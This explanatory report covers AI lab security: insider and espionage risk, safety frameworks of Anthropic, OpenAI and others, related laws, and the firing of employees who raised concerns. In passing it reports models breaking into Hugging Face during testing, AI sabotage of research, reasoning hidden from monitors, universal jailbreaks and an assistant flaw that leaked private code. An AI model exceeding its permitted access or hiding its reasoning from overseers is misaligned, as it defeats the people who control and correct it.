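AI tools can also leak information between compartments by accident. If a coding assistant can read all of a lab's code, it may suggest lines from a secret project to someone who isn't allowed to see it. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in GitHub's assistant that let attackers extract code and passwords from other people's private repositories. A lab can reduce the danger by giving an assistant only the permissions of the person using it, but the assistant is then less helpful because it can access less information.

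### Should labs restrict foreign staff?

Labs also try to avoid hiring spies. Google and OpenAI had tightened their vetting of employees and applicants by June 2024, according to Saxena's *Google, OpenAI Scrutinise Staff Amid Fear of China Spying*. Some American companies now sell such screening. One, Strider Technologies, collects data on how foreign agencies approach their targets, such as through Chinese schemes that offer scientists high salaries, and uses AI to flag people for further checks.

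Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until September 2026, wants labs to go further, with mandatory background checks and possibly hiring restrictions like those in the defence industry. He told a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both labs, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. That figure is one former employee's opinion, but his proposal doesn't depend on it. An authoritarian government can threaten an employee's parents or offer her brother a job, so even a completely loyal employee may be vulnerable. An American-born colleague with no family abroad is harder to pressure in this way.

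AI labs depend heavily on foreign researchers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all employ many of them, and China produces much of the world's best AI talent. A lab that excluded foreign researchers to prevent leaks would lose people it couldn't easily replace. Some would go to competitors, perhaps in China, and take what they knew with them, so the policy could itself cause leaks.

Nationality is also a poor way to identify spies. If a lab had 1,000 foreign employees and five were spies, excluding all 1,000 would stop the five but also exclude 995 innocent people. A check that caught four of the five and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others would leave the lab with about 54 people to investigate properly, 50 of them innocent. Either approach would miss spies who are citizens. Robert Hanssen, who sold American secrets to Moscow, and Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, were both Americans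 with security clearances.

The risk of discrimination goes beyond hiring. Design & Reuse noted concerns that the focus on Chinese espionage could encourage xenophobia in the industry. Managers might quietly keep a Chinese researcher off important projects without accusing her of anything, so she couldn't defend herself. This is unfair to her and could make the lab less secure, because she might not report an approach by a foreign agent for fear of confirming her colleagues' suspicions.

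It would be fairer to vet everyone who handles the most sensitive material, whatever their nationality, and to look for specific warning signs such as a hidden second job. The lab would have to repeat the checks. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets for China. According to Axios, a Chinese start-up had offered him a job as its chief technology officer around the time he began taking files, so a check when Google hired him would have come too early. RAND's level 5 calls for cleared staff "or an equivalent verification process". Under the second option, a lab could itself vet foreigners, who generally can't get American clearances.

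### Has anyone measured the cost?

No lab or outside researcher appears to have published a measurement of how much these controls slow research. The accounts of OpenAI's tents are anonymous and include no figures. OpenAI has released many models since 2025, so the tents didn't stop its progress, but outsiders can't tell how much they slowed it.

RAND describes the costs but does not quantify them. Of the 20 experts it consulted, it lists one as a specialist in AI research and eight in security engineering or leadership, so its account relies mostly on people who design such controls rather than people who work under them. The experts mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strict controls were expensive, but they disagreed about whether the extra security was worth it.

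A lab could fairly easily collect better evidence by recording how long researchers wait for access and how often two teams unknowingly run the same experiment, both before and after it restricts access to a project.

Even a rough estimate would help a lab decide whether controls against leaks are worth the research time they take. If controls slowed research by a tenth, the lab would lose 1.2 months of progress a year. A leak that wiped out a 12-month lead over a rival would be ten times as large a loss, so the controls would be worthwhile if they cut the yearly chance of such a leak by more than 10 percentage points. With a three-month lead, they would have to cut it by more than 40 points. A lab in a close race therefore has less to gain from secrecy and may sensibly choose to be more open, at least if it considers only its rival. But the same leak might also help a hostile state years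 behind both labs.

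## How do lab policies and laws rank security against release?

Labs have written down some of their choices between security and speed in safety frameworks, which are published policies that state which protections a lab will have in place at each level of model capability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. A framework matters most when a model is ready but the required security isn't. The lab then has to delay the model, lower the requirement or break its commitment.

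### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first framework put security above release. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risks acceptable, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the promise. The promise didn't depend on what rivals did. Anthropic grouped the measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and each model's abilities determined the level it needed. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon needed the ASL-3 security standard, and Anthropic had to delay the model if the company hadn't met that standard.

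A company can keep such a promise by improving its security or by changing what the promise requires. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the group of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop. The old text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard no longer covered a skilled engineer who wanted to sell the weights, or an employee with modest technical skills whom a foreign government had blackmailed. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

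Anthropic explained the change in its policy's changelog, which also appears in the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It reasoned that the danger from biological weapons comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. For models that speed up AI research, it thought the main danger was sabotage by the AI, which doesn't require theft.

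The argument about biological weapons is weak, because a single thief who posted the weights online would give many people a model without safeguards. The small number of capable employees isn't very reassuring either, because even a few dozen trusted people can together pose a large risk, as in Nevo's example. Anthropic remained free to defend itself against skilled insiders, and its rule that two people must authorise access makes theft harder for them too. But it relaxed the standard just before it had to comply.

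On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise itself. Its rewritten policy separates the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever others do, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem, in which every lab would be better off if all were careful, but a lab that is careful alone loses out. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

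For theft, this argument is stronger when the race is close. If Anthropic's model is well ahead, delaying it until the defences are ready keeps the best model away from thieves, even if a rival is careless with a weaker one. If the rival's model is just as good, a spy can steal that one instead, so Anthropic's delay achieves much less. The argument therefore doesn't count against a promise to wait whenever Anthropic has a clear lead, and Anthropic retained a narrow promise of that kind.

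In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz described a larger loss. He wrote that the point of the old safety levels, for outsiders, was to make Anthropic do what it had agreed to even if that became expensive, or at least admit that it hadn't. GovAI was more sympathetic, and judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow. But it worried that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

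Both are partly right. A promise that a company will abandon under pressure falsely reassures outsiders. But the old promise had some force even without a court to enforce it, because Anthropic had to rewrite its policy publicly and face a lot of criticism to abandon it. That deterrent is weaker under the new policy, which commits Anthropic to less.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate. This is much weaker than a duty to pause, since any company already has that freedom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wanted the industry to slow down. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

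### Roadmaps in place of requirements

Anthropic replaced part of the old commitment with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals for security and other protections. It describes these as goals "against which we will openly grade our progress", not hard commitments. It also says it will try not to weaken goals just because it can't reach them.

Anthropic calls the roadmap a forcing function, meaning something that makes people do work they would otherwise put off. It says it needs one because security and safety work requires collaboration, and sometimes sacrifices, from several parts of the company and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities.

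Anthropic had used the same term for the old policy. In a post explaining the rewrite, it said it had hoped the policy would compel it to treat important safeguards as requirements for launching and training new models. A product manager whose model can't launch until the weights are safe has a selfish reason to lend the security team her engineers. Under a roadmap, she can launch anyway, and if the company misses a goal a few months later, the embarrassment falls on the company as a whole.

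The roadmap has produced some results. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched several "moonshot" research projects into unconventional ways to achieve very high security, and then set more detailed goals for them. In October it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks almost three months before its target date, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). But launching a research project doesn't protect model weights, and the jailbreak system guards against misuse by customers, not theft. Neither goal seems to have required Anthropic to delay a product.

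### What Anthropic's policy requires now

Anthropic's current policy sets out what the company plans to do at each level of capability and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The two differ widely for the most dangerous models.

For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, the level meant to defend against state-backed attackers. For its own models, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and apply them to more uses. For models that could automate AI research, it again recommends about SL4 to the industry, plus controls that would stop even a malicious chief executive. Its own plans for these models are the moonshot projects and a central log of all critical development work, which AI would search for security threats and suspicious insiders.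 Anthropic has therefore said in writing that the most capable models need protection from powerful insiders, a group its standard for weaker models excluded, but it hasn't made that protection a condition for building the models.

Anthropic promises to delay a model in only two situations, and both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate AI research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to such a model, for as long as it keeps a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong protections and its own are worse.

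Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model, and its defences would stop a criminal gang but not an intelligence agency. One rival has a similar model and poor security. A lab feels the most pressure to hurry in this situation, but neither promise applies, because Anthropic isn't ahead and its competitors aren't all careful. It may therefore carry on.

Anthropic would still have to justify the decision in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally make the final decision. If the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve it. This makes it harder to use rivals as an excuse. The policy gives the CISO no role in the decision.

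In July 2026, Anthropic also limited who sees the complete reports. It used to share them with all staff who had regular clearance, but now promises full copies to at least 200 employees and lightly edited ones to the rest. It explained that some information was so sensitive that access had to be restricted further as the company grew. This is reasonable protection against leaks, but fewer employees can now check whether the full evidence supports a launch.

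### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 is stricter as written. It defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For a model that reaches High, OpenAI requires security controls during development and other safeguards before release. A model reaches High in self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled engineering assistant. Security controls are the only protection the framework requires for such a model.

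The controls include limiting access to what a person's job requires, having several people approve changes to critical infrastructure, monitoring logs around the clock and hiring outside auditors. OpenAI also refers to general security standards such as ISO 27001. These measures are sensible, but the list doesn't specify how capable an attacker they should stop, and a lab could adopt all of them and still be anywhere from SL2 to SL4.

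The framework is also unclear about what happens if a High model is ready and the controls aren't. The chief executive has the final word over the Safety Advisory Group, and the framework lets him accept any remaining risk.

At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework has the firmest wording in any of the labs' policies. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets OpenAI resume development once it has specified these measures, even if it has not put them in place. A separate passage partly closes this gap by requiring extra safeguards during development.

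OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became that capable. But on August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model still in development. A model with Critical abilities could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework 11 days after the announcement.

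OpenAI announced stricter controls for Astra, including isolated test environments and better protection for the weights, and paused only the activities that didn't yet meet them. It could argue that this satisfied the framework, because it had specified the new controls at once. But a company that sets a standard on the day it has to apply it can choose one that much of its work already meets.

The threshold did have an effect. OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still on hold on August 18, and that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. It released Astra two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly stronger protections. The release came 27 days after the first warning.

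OpenAI has since added a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This is closer to a real requirement than the old wording because a model can't advance without approval. However, OpenAI says only that its advisory group "may" review these decisions, so research or product leaders might be able to make some of them alone.

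The *Preparedness Framework* also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has to rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

OpenAI's clause sets a requirement and loosens it when a rival is careless, while Anthropic requires a delay only when it leads or its rivals are careful. OpenAI's version is better for outsiders because the company has to announce that it is lowering its standards. But OpenAI may need only modest safeguards to stay "more protective" than a careless rival.

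### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework, revised in 2025, is the most specific about theft because it ties dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for a model that gives significant help with biological weapons, and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Google DeepMind warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other labs did.

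Meta's first framework, from February 2025, required the company to stop developing a model that posed a Critical risk. It also called for protection against hacking and theft, but only as far as this was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The second condition puts business needs ahead of security. A model counted as Critical only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so Meta's model could fall below the threshold if a rival released an equally capable one.

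xAI chose a single goal in August 2025. Its security should prevent a motivated thief who doesn't work for a state from stealing critical information about its models. This is clearer than OpenAI's list of practices because it names an attacker, but it doesn't rise as models become more dangerous, and it leaves out the attackers who worry RAND most.

| Framework | Trigger | Security it calls for | Who decides | How rivals matter |
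|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Model could help create new biological weapons or automate AI research | About SL4 for the industry; at least ASL-3 for itself | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Must delay only if well ahead or if all rivals are careful |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical capability | List of practices for High; no published standard for Critical | Chief executive or someone he designates | May lower safeguards after a rival's careless release |
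| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Model reaches a critical capability level | SL2 to SL4, as a recommendation | Internal councils | Adoption may depend on other labs |
| Meta, February 2025 | High or Critical risk | Protection from theft, for Critical where commercially practicable | Senior leaders | Counts only dangers that existing tools don't already pose |

### How precise are the promises?

The most detailed comparison of these policies is by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they quoted the text behind it and suggested improvements.

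Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best competitor on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the benchmark's difficulty doesn't fully explain the low scores.

Protection against theft falls under "risk treatment", together with safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe. The median score for risk treatment was 21 percent, and the best available practice again added up to 54 percent. These scores cover several subjects, so a company with good security could still score badly if its other safeguards were weak.

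The criteria call for paired thresholds. When a measure of danger reaches a set level, a measure of protection must reach a corresponding level, and the company should commit to pausing if it can't. For example, a lab might promise not to train a model that would score above a certain level on a hacking test until a hired team of attackers has tried for three months to reach the weights and failed. Anyone who saw the results could tell whether the lab had kept its word. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often described acceptable risk with words such as "severe", without measurable conditions. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

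They also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for big steps like pausing development, and often didn't make clear who could veto a decision. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent because it describes the job of its Responsible Scaling Officer in detail.

The study's criteria build on a proposal by one of its authors, and scoring a vague sentence takes judgment. The study also measures what companies have promised rather than what they do, so a lab with excellent security and a short policy would score badly. Anthropic's score of 34 percent is for the policy it replaced two months later. The new policy would probably lose marks for dropping the promise to pause, though it might gain some for its published reports and outside reviews.

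### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes part of this system compulsory. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a level of protection, so a company could meet this requirement by describing weak security accurately and maintaining it.

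The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $1 million every eight minutes. A lab might worry more about publicity and a court order than about the fine.

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A lab could be fined for pledging SL4 and falling short, but it would be hard to prove that a lab had broken a pledge of "appropriate" security. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a compliance document separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and OpenAI keeps its *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators separate from its *Preparedness Framework*.

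OpenAI's two documents differ. The governance framework has no clause about rivals, and in it OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it first adds enough protection. That commitment is firm, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. In the chapter on protecting weights, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures such as encryption and staff screening, but it doesn't make a release depend on any of them.

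New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A stolen model can cause such harm, so the ban might have forced a lab to delay a release over poor security. But the governor negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. Companies will have to describe how they protect their model weights, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

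The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the buildings and machines that hold them. Companies can show they comply by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act.

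A company that signs the code must decide which attackers its security should stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. It must then put measures in place to stop them. The code lists specific ones, such as encrypting weights, keeping a register of every device that stores them and checking the backgrounds of people with access. Unlike the Californian law, the code therefore sets a minimum standard, which is roughly SL3. Whether a company must also be able to stop foreign intelligence services depends largely on the threats it expects to face.

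Under the code, companies also agree to develop or sell a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and security is part of that judgment. But they write the criteria themselves. They can replace a listed measure with another that serves the same purpose, and can phase in protections as a model becomes more capable.

European Union fines are large enough to affect a company's security decisions. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company earning $16.8 billion a quarter, 3 percent of annual revenue is about $2 billion. In the earlier worked example, a company rejected a security control because it cost $50 million more than it saved. A 2.5 percent chance of a $2 billion fine would offset that $50 million, but a certain fine of $1 million would not. The Commission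 would first have to show that the company's security was inadequate, which is difficult when the company has set its own security goal.

None of these texts puts security above release unconditionally. OpenAI's halt at Critical and the European code come closest, but OpenAI writes the standard that ends its halt, and companies that sign the code decide which risks are acceptable. Anthropic's original promise was firmer than either because it applied regardless of what rivals did, but Anthropic could rewrite it and eventually did. A security engineer can cite any of these documents to argue against a launch, but the company decides whether the document's conditions have been met.

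## How have labs treated employees who raised concerns?

Labs mostly judge for themselves whether they have kept their security promises, so outsiders may learn of a failure only if an employee speaks up. But employees have a duty to protect the company's secrets, and describing a weak defence can help a thief. Most of the public evidence about how labs handle this conflict concerns OpenAI.

### Warnings about OpenAI's security

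Five people told Reuters, in a November 2026 report carried by NDTV, that OpenAI's staff were worried about its security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Employees told senior executives and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily get sensitive information about the company's technology. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

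The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. They said that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing or doing enough to secure them. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to Frenkel and colleagues, who saw the messages. The employees said that OpenAI added no new security measures.

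OpenAI didn't address the individual warnings in its replies to the two reports. It told Reuters that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and that its recent actions show its security programme "doing its job". It told the Times that it takes every concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues, but also recognised "a need to move faster".

The Times account is stronger than the Reuters one because the Times reporters saw the emails. Reuters relied on the memories of anonymous people, some of whom may have had grievances. Neither report shows how often OpenAI's managers listened to warnings. A warning that leads to a quick fix rarely becomes news, and reporters had good reason to look for ignored ones after the Hugging Face incident. Even if managers acted on 180 of 200 warnings in a year, the other 20 would be enough for a damning article. It's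 also unclear whether the monitoring the two employees wanted would have stopped the models.

Outsiders who gave their names had similar experiences, which makes the employees' accounts more believable. When Hacktron told OpenAI about its July break-in, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's CISO, wrote that it was "pretty sad" Hacktron's researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle, who analyses software for the non-profit Objective-See Foundation, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats. He said his report stalled in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded. A company can't rely on informal contacts like these, because many people who find a flaw won't know whom to call.

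### Leopold Aschenbrenner

The best-known dispute over a security warning began in early 2023, when a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a reprinted New York Times story.

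In April 2023, OpenAI executives told staff and the board that a hacker had broken into an internal forum. They didn't tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. OpenAI said it had found and fixed the underlying problem, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024).

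Reuters later reported that the stolen details concerned GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. OpenAI said the hacker had seen only Slack channels open to the whole company. That isn't very reassuring, since OpenAI kept much of its research documentation on Slack.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which warned that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members later that year, after the break-in.

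OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 after an investigation into leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reported Aschenbrenner's account that the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had removed a sensitive detail from the document before sharing it. He also said that OpenAI's human resources department had formally warned him for taking his memo to the board, and that the company later told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again.

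OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. It also disputed his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the break-in and told the board about it before he joined. If so, his memo didn't reveal the break-in to the directors, but it could still have told them that the company's defences remained weak.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he gave a document to outsiders, but disagree about why he was fired. Izmailov's dismissal is some evidence for OpenAI's account, because he isn't known to have complained about security. The formal warning would be strong evidence for Aschenbrenner's account, but he is the only public source for it. It would help to know whether other employees sent drafts to outside researchers and kept their jobs. If many did, the leak was probably a pretext for firing a critic.

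If Aschenbrenner's account is right, OpenAI's staff couldn't safely raise concerns with the board. He took his memo to the board rather than to a journalist or a regulator, and the board oversees the chief executive and already had a right to the company's secrets.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

OpenAI could also put pressure on people after they left. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up at least 85 percent of his family's wealth.

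Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. Within days, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and dropped it from its exit papers.

Such a clause can silence people even if the company never enforces it. Suppose a former engineer owns $2 million in shares and thinks she has a 5 percent chance of losing them if she criticises the company's security. Her expected cost of speaking up is $100,000, and nearly all the benefit goes to other people. The company faces the same externality when it decides how much to spend on security.

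Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on current employees who wanted to publish research about the risks of very advanced AI, and that the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what they could publish. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune. His claim is hard to check because there is no record of the papers that researchers decide not to write.

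In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers they worried about were legal. They asked companies to drop bans on criticism, support open discussion of risks, and set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

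The signatories accepted that companies need to protect trade secrets. Their most controversial request was that companies not retaliate against people who publicly reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. It's hard to settle who should decide that the channels have failed, because an employee may give up too early and a company can always say it's still looking into the problem. A good internal channel also protects a lab's secrets, because fewer employees will feel they have to go public.

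### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on October 1, 2026. The dispute arose from two pieces of work that brought them close to the company's secrets.

The first concerned how AI models reason. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Some newer designs would let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni and colleagues wrote a similar one inside OpenAI. Balesni said he had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. This account comes from *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by the Hindustan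 Times.

The second was the inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examine some of its records, and made Korbak the main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help. Mia Glaese, who ran safety and research at OpenAI, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little.

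On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the team named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The team found that some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters, and the researchers deny sharing any outside the company.

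OpenAI gave each of them a different explanation, by their accounts:

- Balesni said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and that it implied he had leaked intellectual property.
- Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job.
- Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for reading an executive's email. She said that she had once needed access to the inbox, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it.

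OpenAI told the Journal that it didn't object to Wang's access, which leaves it unclear what she did wrong. It also said its staff weren't approved to use Signal for this, but that Signal wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. In an October 9 statement, reprinted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company said it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. It said it forgives good-faith mistakes and has never fired anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also said the three had broken its rules more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report.

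The researchers believe that OpenAI punished them for their views. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Balesni wrote that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In an open letter, they said that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

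The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons for not publishing its findings, such as the researchers' privacy or the secrets involved, but a company that had acted on a pretext would give much the same reasons. The researchers are named and have given detailed accounts, but they have an interest in the outcome and may not know everything the investigators found. The disappearing messages are consistent with both accounts. Korbak said that people throughout Silicon Valley consider them basic security practice, but they also prevent an employer from checking what its staff told an outsider.

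Critics will also sometimes lose their jobs for unrelated reasons. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz cites Wang's estimate that 8 to 10 percent of frontier lab employees had signed a public letter asking for slower AI development. If a lab with 5,000 employees dismissed 1 percent for misconduct each year, it would fire four or five signatories a year by chance. Chance is a weaker explanation for the OpenAI firings, because the company fired three well-known critics on one day, after asking about their contact with the same outsider.

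OpenAI had a similar dispute in January 2026, when it fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false".

An independent person with access to the evidence could settle much of the October dispute without publishing any secrets. The researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which could at least check whether the investigators had identified specific information that each researcher mishandled, and whether OpenAI had given the same treatment to employees who were less critical of the company.

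The researchers feared that their former colleagues would stop speaking up and that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. Korbak said colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups. His account is second-hand, but fear is a natural response when three people lose their jobs and nobody explains which rule they broke. OpenAI has not cut ties with METR so far. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on November 16.

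### Can a lab guard its secrets and still hear warnings?

Much of the trouble at OpenAI came from unclear rules. Balesni had permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt, who then worked for METR on another matter and later became a suspect in a leak inquiry. An employee in that position needs to know which subjects her permission covers and which apps she may use. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess".

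Anthropic has published part of such a rule. In October 2026 it told employees to share information with METR unless the information belongs to a restricted category, the Journal reported. An employee who speaks frankly to METR therefore doesn't have to prove afterwards that she had permission. But the architecture of Anthropic's models is restricted, because the company thinks it's especially likely to leak. An Anthropic researcher who worried, like Balesni, that a new architecture would hide a model's reasoning might therefore be unable to explain that worry to METR.

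A lab could reduce this problem by letting employees say that a danger exists without sharing details that a thief could use. The researcher could tell METR that a planned model will write down less of its reasoning without explaining how it works. A security engineer could report that nobody has checked the access logs on a cluster for a month without saying which cluster. A short list of such statements that employees can always make without clearance would help them more than a general promise to encourage debate.

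An anonymous channel to the board lets employees bypass a manager who doesn't want to hear about a problem, without secrets leaving the company. But if only five people know about a flaw, an anonymous report still narrows the suspects to five. The board may also lack the expertise to tell a serious warning from a petty one.

Outside evaluators can supply some of that expertise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published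 by NDTV. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing what they cover.

Before these terms were agreed, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted a large say in what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during the talks, but its other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, still needs permission to publish.

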